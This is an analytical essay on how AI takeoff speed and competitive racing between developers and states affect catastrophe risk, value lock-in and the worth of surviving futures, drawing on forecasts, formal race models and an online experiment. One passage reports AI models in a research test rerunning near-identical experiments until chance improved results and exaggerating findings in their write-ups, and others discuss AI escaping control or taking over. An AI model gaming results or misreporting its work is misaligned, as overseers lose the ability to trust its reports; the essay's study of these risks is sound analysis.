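# How Takeoff Speed and AI Race Intensity Affect Catastrophe Risk, Value Lock-in and the Worth of Surviving Futures

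## What takeoff speed, race intensity and value lock-in mean

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from automating AI research to far surpassing humans in every field. Race intensity is how much pressure a developer or state feels to go faster because a rival might get there first. Value lock-in is an event that permanently and greatly narrows the range of values that powerful actors could hold. People who study AI's long-run effects consider the three together because haste might both make a catastrophe more likely and leave any survivors with a future that a few people settled in a hurry.

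Suppose one AI company is about four months ahead of another. Both have AI systems that can do AI research on their own, so each can use its current model to build the next. Each company must decide how thoroughly to check a model before it builds its successor. Each must also decide whose values its systems will serve: the owners', the government's, the users', or some wider set that people would need time to debate. If the leading company pauses for a month to do the checks or settle the question of values properly, and the other keeps going, it loses about a quarter of its lead.

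A gap of that size is realistic. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in its August 2026 policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, that the US led China by roughly four to eight months. Its comparison of benchmark scores, published later that month, gave a lead of about seven months.

The situation does not look remote, either. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer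 was below 4%. The exact dates are therefore very uncertain.

### Takeoff speed, and when takeoff starts

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time it takes to get from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across the board, to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, objects that both endpoints are hard to pin down and prefers to look at effects in the world, such as how many years' worth of progress in batteries, materials and robotics happen in one calendar year. An older report from Open Philanthropy used the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Two people can therefore disagree about takeoff speed simply because they are using different definitions.

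Two milestones define the takeoff period more precisely. It begins with what the AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. An AI qualifies if a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The period ends with Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In one worked example, the AI Futures Project assumes the two milestones are a year and a half apart if everyone goes at full speed. The endpoint falls somewhat short of superintelligence, but somebody could check whether an AI has reached it. The group's forecasters reserve the term "superintelligence" for AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

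In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), takeoff speed depends mostly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. New ideas get harder to find as a field advances. If the AIs' research taste improves fast enough to outweigh that, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, and the fastest simulated takeoffs go from fully automated AI research to superintelligence in months. If it doesn't, the acceleration dies out until more computing power arrives. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, estimated a 30% chance of getting from the Automated Coder milestone to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. These estimates add his own judgement to the model's results, and the builders describe many of the model's inputs as intuitive guesses.

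Timelines concern when takeoff starts, not how fast it goes, so a person can expect it to start very soon and still expect it to be slow. Cotra thinks a good deal of the present disagreement about AI risk comes from this combination. Three people could all expect AI to automate the intellectual work of science by mid-2028 and still disagree about almost everything that matters for policy. One expects wildly superhuman AI within months and centuries' worth of new technology shortly afterwards. Another thinks AI will first have to automate the physical work of making chips and machines, so the same transformation will take years. The third expects research to go modestly faster and little else to change.

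Forecasting models often cover only one of the two quantities. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) estimates when AI research will be automated but, by its author's account, not how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

The distinction also matters for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI by one developer or by a rule that binds all developers. According to the AI Futures Project, slowing down well before the Automated Coder milestone mostly delays the start of takeoff and lengthens takeoff by less. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which stages of AI development are dangerous.

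### Race intensity and the prize

The number of teams in an AI race is a misleading measure of its intensity. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why, using a small mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

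A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. Everybody gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, lowering enmity always lowers the risk, but adding teams can raise or lower it. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and enmity is 0.5. When capability counts for little next to corner-cutting (μ = 1), the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas is about 56% with two teams and 72% with five. When capability counts for a lot (μ = 6), the chance falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. It falls because only weak teams gamble on safety in this case, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. These figures come from a toy model, but the difference between enmity and the number of competitors matters in practice too. A company facing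 one close competitor it distrusts may feel more pressure than a company among ten to whom it would not much mind losing.

Race intensity depends on enmity, how near the rival seems, and what each side thinks winning would bring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Donald Trump's view of what winning would bring: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The prize implied by such talk is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for advantages sufficient to enable an actor "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in the essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Takeoff speed matters because a lead of a few months is larger when more happens in a month. Cotra reasons that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country in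 front probably does get such an advantage.

Nuclear weapons make such an advantage hard to gain, though. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", where a state can subdue rivals but cannot cancel their nuclear deterrent, from a "strategic monopoly" that leaves rivals subject to its will. Only the monopoly fully fits Bostrom's phrase. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that advantage is always relative, so a technology that spreads gradually through many economies, as industrial machinery did, need not give anyone an advantage. The leader also might not keep its lead, because AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

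The likelihood of a decisive strategic advantage is therefore still disputed. A race can start anyway if the racers believe such an advantage is possible, and some clearly do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress explodes.

### Value lock-in, and what makes it premature

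Whoever wins, or whichever group of rivals ends up sharing power, will hold some values or other. The question is whether those values can still change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), gave what the philosopher William MacAskill, writing in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls the best definition he knows. Global value lock-in happens at a particular time if two conditions hold:

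- Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
- After that time, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller part of that range, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor in that civilisation will ever adopt values from outside it.

This definition is looser than the word "lock" suggests, because society can go on changing inside the smaller range. In MacAskill's example, either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence. The dominant country's way of governing might change greatly over the centuries, but which country it was could still affect how well things go in the long run. Lock-in can also happen when the people in charge are able to change course but never will. Since "much smaller" is a matter of degree, no sharp line separates a lock-in from any other event with very lasting effects.

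Power concentration, meaning control over the future by very few people, often accompanies lock-in, but either can occur without the other. A dictator might fall within ten years and leave the future as open as before. Two countries might also stay independent but bind themselves to a treaty that AI systems enforce forever, which is one of several lock-in mechanisms MacAskill describes.

The definition leaves open whether lock-in is bad. Lock-in is premature when it happens before reflection or debate that would have changed the values chosen, so calling it premature is a claim about what people would have concluded with more time. Suppose the two companies in the opening example build a permanent ban on torture into their systems. Another century of debate would presumably leave the ban in place, so locking it in early would do no harm. Suppose instead they permanently settle whether AIs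 can have legal rights. People have barely begun to debate that question, and an answer fixed in 2027 could easily differ from the one they would reach by 2100. A changed answer is not automatically a better one, so anyone who worries about premature lock-in is also assuming that reflection tends to help.

### Counting takeover once

Under a strict reading of the definition, an AI takeover is itself a value lock-in, because the powerful actors are now AIs and their values persist. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if AI disempowers or even kills humanity, it will probably go on to build a civilisation of its own, so civilisation would continue under AI control. A takeover can be classed as either a catastrophe or a lock-in, as long as it is not counted as both.

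Permanent loss of control to AI is better classed as a catastrophe than as value lock-in, and it more often is. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence as a failure to survive, even if humans do not die out. Under that convention, a catastrophe is either human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI, and every other future is a surviving future, however good or bad it is. Lock-in then concerns only which human-held or human-approved values prevail in surviving futures, and who had a say in them.

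The sorting matters because of a simple piece of accounting that comes from MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, and that he and Philip Trammell derive in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). The expected value of the future is the probability of survival times its value given survival, plus the probability of catastrophe times its value given catastrophe. Set the value of extinction at zero and treat takeover as close enough to zero to ignore. The second half drops out, which leaves:

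expected value = probability of survival × value given survival

Value here is a fraction of the best feasible future, which MacAskill and Trammell place at the 99.99th centile of how well things could go. With MacAskill's illustrative figures, an 80% chance of survival and a value given survival of 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. If the 20% of catastrophes are all takeovers, also counting them as badly locked-in futures would lower value given survival from 10% to 8%. The future would then be worth only 6.4% (80% of 8%), because the same disasters would have reduced the total twice.

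The convention is imperfect. MacAskill and Trammell define survival by value, so any event that all but guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero counts as not surviving, whoever caused it. If only extinction and loss of control count as not surviving, a worthless human dictatorship counts as survival and lowers the value given survival. This classification is more useful for studying the effects of lock-in. Dropping the term is a bigger simplification, and anyone who thinks that AIs that seized control might go on to have lives of real worth should restore it.

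MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse expect value given survival to be low, because the best futures are a narrow target that society is unlikely to reach. In their view, a world without today's glaring evils and with plenty of everything people now want could still miss most of what was possible. Others think the target is wide, so many different futures would come close to the best without anyone aiming carefully. Even if the target is narrow, people may still reach it by coming to agree on what is good or by bargaining with those who do not care about it.

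MacAskill uses the formula to compare work on survival with work on better futures, but it is equally useful for examining how a single cause affects both factors. A fast takeoff and an intense race may leave less time to check AI systems and to debate what they should serve. That would make catastrophe more likely and, if catastrophe is avoided, make people more likely to live permanently under values chosen too soon.

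## How takeoff speed and competition affect each other

Takeoff speed and race intensity probably reinforce each other. A faster takeoff makes a lead more valuable, which gives rivals more reason to race. Racing can speed up takeoff because developers put more of their computing power and staff into making AI more capable. Simple arithmetic supports the claim about leads, though a big lead may bring less power than it seems to. The claim about racing depends on how companies and governments behave under pressure, and there is much less evidence for it.

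### What a lead is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every d months, and one developer follows the same path as another, L months behind. The leader is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, 8 times if it doubles every two months and 64 times if it doubles every month.

By the same formula, a one-month pause shrinks the leader's advantage by a factor of 2^(1/d), however large the lead. The table includes the company from the opening example, which is four months ahead and considering a one-month pause.

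| Capability doubles every | Six-month lead | Four-month lead | Four-month lead after a one-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 months | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 64 | 16 | 8 |

A company that pauses for a month loses about 6% of its advantage over a rival if capability doubles yearly, and half of it if capability doubles monthly. So a company that would happily spend a month on extra safety tests in a slow takeoff might refuse in a fast one, even if its rival is no closer and it trusts that rival as much as before.

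In the seven-month row, "capability" means the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time they take people. This is a common measure, and the think tank IFP puts its doubling time at roughly seven months. An AI that can handle tasks 64 times as long does not make its owner 64 times as powerful, and nobody has a good way to convert task length into power.

The formula also assumes that the follower stays exactly L months behind. A follower with fewer chips might drop further back, and one that copies the leader might catch up. Even with a constant lag, the advantage is temporary if progress levels off. A follower six months behind would reach the same level six months after the leader, so the leader would have to use a 64-fold advantage before then.

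### From a large lead to dominance

Theft is the most direct way to lose a lead. If a state steals the leader's best model and has it running two weeks later, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of 64 to about 1.4, assuming capability doubles every month. But the thief still needs chips to run the model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that the US would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the US tightened its export controls. A thief with an eleventh of the computing power could run about an eleventh as many copies, so stealing the model would not make the two sides equal.

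Distillation is a weaker form of copying, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, accuses Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale and says it is one reason they have stayed close despite having far fewer chips. If Anthropic is right, a developer that seems far ahead in research skill can have models that are only slightly better than its rivals' models.

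*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A country with a hundred new weapon designs still has to build the weapons. This objection is weaker for software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. The same skill at finding flaws would help attackers, who don't need factories. If a short lead ever brings a sudden military advantage, it seems most likely to start with cyberattacks.

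Nuclear deterrence is harder to overcome. A leader would have to find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets almost nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the same essay cites, argues that even superintelligence would struggle to get past a rival's countermeasures. A leader that found most of the submarines would still face retaliation from the rest.

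Together, these obstacles make it doubtful that a six-month lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, except perhaps in the fastest takeoffs. They do less to reduce the pressure to race, because a government may consider even a 10% chance of being dominated far too high. In a fast takeoff, it would also have less time to find out whether its fear was justified.

### How competition could speed up takeoff

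A developer has a limited number of chips and researchers to divide among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. To manage automated AI research, IFP proposes moving resources out of the riskiest research and into safety work and products. Racing would move them the other way, and IFP warns that competitive pressure could lead companies to invest in capabilities at the expense of monitoring and control.

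A company in a race could speed up its capability research by taking computing power from safety research or from customers. Suppose it uses 50% of its computing power for customers, 40% for capability research and 10% for safety research. Moving all of the safety share to capability research would give that research 25% more computing power, while moving half of the customers' share would give it over 60% more. If real companies divide their computing power in roughly this way, cutting safety research adds a lot of danger for fairly little speed. Cutting the customers' share adds more speed, but customers' payments help buy the chips. Skipping a month of safety testing that delays the next model, however, would save a whole month.

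Competition can also slow AI progress. Rivals keep secrets, so each has to rediscover what the others know. When METR assessed Anthropic this autumn, Anthropic redacted material that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition for customers also diverts chips from running experiments to answering users' questions. Economists have found that competition encourages innovation in some conditions and discourages it in others, as Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) note in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. With AI, competition probably speeds progress up more than it slows it down, because the potential rewards look so large to the competitors, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

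Measuring this would require knowing how developers divide their computing power and how that division changes when a rival gets close. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

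### An experiment on people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race by pairing participants online and asking each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

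Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap. The researchers set the cap at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups and kept the rest of the game the same.

The cap greatly changes the incentives. Games last nine rounds on average under these rules. Over nine rounds, a player who always plays Unsafe against an opponent who always plays Safe collects about 122 units before any setback. With the risk of a setback included, the expected payoff is about 109 units under the 10% cap and 12 under the 90% cap, compared with 59 each when both players always play Safe.

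The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% of the time under both the 60% and 90% caps. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Players' general taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict Unsafe play.

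In the main analysis, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. There, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

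The paper's title stresses falling behind, but the evidence that it matters is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead went with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next (p = 0.048). This effect is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play, as estimated. The researchers explored position and the opponent's moves after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading these associations as cause and effect. People seemed to respond to their opponent more than to large changes in risk, and perhaps also to their position.

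The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor. That would require a comparison group whose members developed the technology without one. The results also may not carry over to AI companies and governments. The stakes were a few pounds, and companies have boards, lawyers and regulators that the online participants did not have.

The game also differed from a real race to powerful AI in who bore the risk. A player who lost the race was safe, whereas a careful developer that loses can still die in the winner's catastrophe. Caution therefore protects a developer less, which might make real racers less careful than the players were. But a developer that expects a catastrophe to kill its own staff and their families has a much stronger reason to be careful than a player who might lose £2.

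The players also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a company sees little of its rival's safety work and a government sees less. If people mostly copy what they think the other side is doing, an actor that can't see its rival's choices and assumes the worst could start cutting corners when the rival has cut none. Copying can also favour safety, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. Developers that made their precautions visible might therefore lead their rivals to take some too.

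### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies have allowed them to change their safeguards in response to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

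These clauses resemble a strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's model of their game, which was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. That strategy outperformed the others when the cap on risk was 90%. The clauses make sense for a single company, because its restraint may protect few people if a rival has already released something dangerous. But every company can reason this way, so one careless developer could lead all the others to loosen their safeguards. Requiring companies to announce the change publicly helps, because it gives governments a chance to step in.

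Clauses that permit weaker safeguards show that these companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but do not prove that anyone has used the clauses. In May 2026, Anthropic similarly warned that a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese labs would push companies to release models faster, without prudent safety measures, and make governments reluctant to regulate. It used this to argue for a bigger American lead.

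Companies also have discretion over when their own thresholds apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This finding does not show that competition influenced Anthropic's judgement, but pressure from rivals would probably matter most in borderline cases like this one.

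### How fast AI research is speeding up

The best public evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models have improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

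*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

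Doubling the pace of progress halves the doubling time, which squares the capability ratio between a leader and a rival who is a fixed time behind. If the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half, a four-month lead makes the leader 2.2 times as capable as the rival instead of 1.5 times. This is a real increase in the stakes for rivals, but with monthly doubling the same lead would make the leader 16 times as capable.

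The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when it started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, so perhaps it got the same one-time boost later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does find that the best scores on its index started rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together also fits this explanation fairly well.

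Which explanation is right matters a lot for takeoff, because a new training method would raise the speed of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising it. IFP reports that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that outsiders see only the released models, and that Anthropic's internal ones make the acceleration much harder to deny. METR saw those internal results, which is a good reason to give its view more weight than the public data alone would justify.

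Progress on pretraining loss at OpenAI appears to have sped up even more. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

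OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, as the forum user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026). Fixing the problem would have released two years of delayed progress at once, even if AI had done none of the research, so OpenAI's takeoff is not necessarily running at seven times the old speed. The measure itself is also limited. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, the stage where models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

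AI systems also still struggle to do research by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of AI chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method was slow and, adjusted for that, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance made the results look better, and they exaggerated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the human method even though they had probably seen it in training.

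This was a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. The result is also compatible with METR's estimate. An AI can double the speed of a research team by writing code and running experiments while people choose the ideas and check the results. As long as people have to check the results, they limit how fast research can go. A company under race pressure might be tempted to check less so that research can go faster.

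### The gap between rivals

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the US led China by roughly four to eight months, and its estimates are still the most specific available. In a paper from May, Anthropic said only that the best US models were at least several months ahead. Comparing released models could understate the gap if American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do.

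The gap in chips is much wider. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic expects this gap to lengthen the lead in AI, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and, increasingly, more AI systems that do research. It thinks tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

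Such a lead might ease American developers' worries about China, but they would still be competing with each other. OpenAI dominated the frontier for a while after 2024, and nostalgebraist reads the benchmark data as showing that Anthropic has since caught up and taken its place. Each company's nearest rival is American. A growing American lead could also give Chinese developers more reason to cut corners, if falling behind makes people take more risks, as the experiment weakly suggests.

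### Whether there is a race at all

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe the race, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States. In 2024, for instance, a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

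Anthropic gives a more alarming picture of China, citing tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips, military purchases of commercial AI systems, and well-funded labs trying to reach the frontier. This is good evidence that China's government wants to be a leading AI power, but weaker evidence that it is rushing to build superintelligence. Anthropic itself notes that Beijing's AI+ Initiative gives high priority to integrating AI into the economy and the state, and that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

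The two aims create very different amounts of pressure. A country that mainly wants useful AI in its factories and ministries loses six months of benefits if it is six months late, while a country that believes the first superintelligence will rule the world could lose everything from the same delay. So if China's leaders hold the more modest aim, they have much less reason to accept dangerous shortcuts, and American developers who cite China to justify their own shortcuts are partly responding to a race for superintelligence that China isn't in.

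Chinese leaders who hear American officials talk about winning might soon decide to race too, and a fast takeoff would make that decision more urgent. US officials could then cite China's reaction as proof that they had been right all along. Persuading both governments that neither is racing might prevent this, but it would not reduce the competition between American companies.

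## How racing through takeoff changes the risk of catastrophe

Racing raises the risk of catastrophe mainly because it leaves less time for safety research before each more powerful AI arrives. Economists have recently tried to calculate how much risk it adds, and whether rivals who all fear the same catastrophe would slow down voluntarily. They reach very different answers, largely because they make different assumptions about how much one developer can reduce the danger by slowing down.

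Much of this work builds on Armstrong and colleagues. Their model covers what the teams know as well as enmity and the number of teams, and more information usually makes a disaster more likely. In one case, two teams have maximum enmity (e = 1) and capability varies over twice the range of safety (μ = 2). The chance of disaster is then zero if neither team knows how capable anyone is, 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything, because a leader that sees a rival close behind reduces safety to stay ahead. Each team makes only one choice, though, so the model doesn't represent takeoff speed.

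### How danger builds up during takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time to the race. Three companies go through the takeoff period, and capability, F, rises from 0 at its start to 1 at its end. Hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet. At any moment it equals:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

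The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger of having AI of a given capability in use. An AI that behaves well this month might still escape control next month, so state hazard builds up as long as the AI is running.

The term k(F) × dF/dt, where dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises, is the step hazard: the danger of moving up to a stronger AI whose behaviour nobody knows yet. Doubling this speed doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total step hazard for a given gain in capability stays the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, credits the distinction between state and step hazard to Bostrom's 2014 book.

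Safety knowledge, S, lowers both kinds of hazard by multiplying them by e^(−S). In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts both hazards to about 36% of what they would otherwise be. This reduction also applies to every later, stronger AI.

Slowing down therefore exposes the world to each level of AI for more months, but people know more about controlling AI by the time they reach each level. Delay makes the world safer only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra exposure adds.

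The chance of catastrophe depends on the hazard added up over time. If the total is H, the chance is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1% a month for a year totals 0.12 and gives an 11% chance. In the main scenario, a company at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Takeoff then takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

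Most of that danger comes late. The first half of the climb takes about 15 months and the second half only three, because computing power keeps growing and better AI does faster research. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half. This implies a 29% chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months and, if the world survives those, a 65% chance in the last three.

### What would make a company wait

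Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the fall in total hazard if a company finished takeoff a month later, with 1% meaning a fall of 0.01. At full speed, V is 8.3%, because an extra month of learning removes nearly 11% and an extra month of exposure adds back 2.6%. V is higher when the companies are going faster, so they slow down until it falls to the lowest value for which they are still willing to wait.

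A common rule that delays all the companies equally puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. The only cost is the delay in profits, which Gan puts at r = 0.25% a month. The companies would jointly accept another month of delay whenever V is at least r.

A company that decides alone gains less safety by waiting. Each of the N companies produces an equal share of the hazard, so one company out of three removes only a third of V by slowing down, but it still bears the full r. It will wait only if V/N is at least r, which means V must be at least Nr, or 0.75% with three companies.

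A prize for speed adds a much larger cost to waiting than delayed profits do. In Gan's model, if there is no catastrophe, every company is worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. Three equal companies each have a one-in-three chance of the prize, so each expects 2B. A company that arrives a month after the others loses about 1.7 percentage points of its chance, which costs it 0.05B, or 2.5% of what it expects. Delayed profits cost it another 0.25%, so waiting costs 2.75% in total. Since the company removes only a third of V by waiting, V has to be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for waiting to be worthwhile.

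The general condition for a racing company to wait is V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half in this case) and κ measures how much a head start helps. With κ at 0.075, a company a year ahead has about 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning.

| | V needed to justify waiting a month | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
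|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Deciding alone, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The research shares under a common rule are tiny because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A company that halves its research share delays the end of takeoff only from 18 months to 22, so it has to cut its share by much more than half to go slowly.

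The last row is the most relevant to a country acting alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the US stopped, so American companies could not take 69 months unless China slowed down too. A year's delay still helps a lot, but in this version of the model the chance of catastrophe remains almost one in two.

Companies could use the year much better if they could vary their research share over time. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a plan in which they first put all their computing power into safety research, then follow the original full-speed path up to a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so they can follow the path with an eighth of it instead of half, and spend the rest on more safety research. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the main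 scenario. But customers would get no service for the first two years, and few companies could survive that without outside money.

### More rivals, stronger prizes and lone restraint

In Gan's model, race intensity depends heavily on how much a head start helps (κ). If κ were half as large, the same three companies would take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as large, they would put all the computing power they could into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

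Companies also race harder when there are more of them. Two companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five go as fast as they can and face an 81% chance. For these figures, Gan assumes that extra companies add no danger of their own. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, extra companies do not always make the others race harder, but the total risk still rises with each company added, from one to five.

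*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a more divided industry is more dangerous. In its model, dividing the industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. This agreement makes the 2013 model's exception, where extra teams can reduce the danger, look less important in practice.

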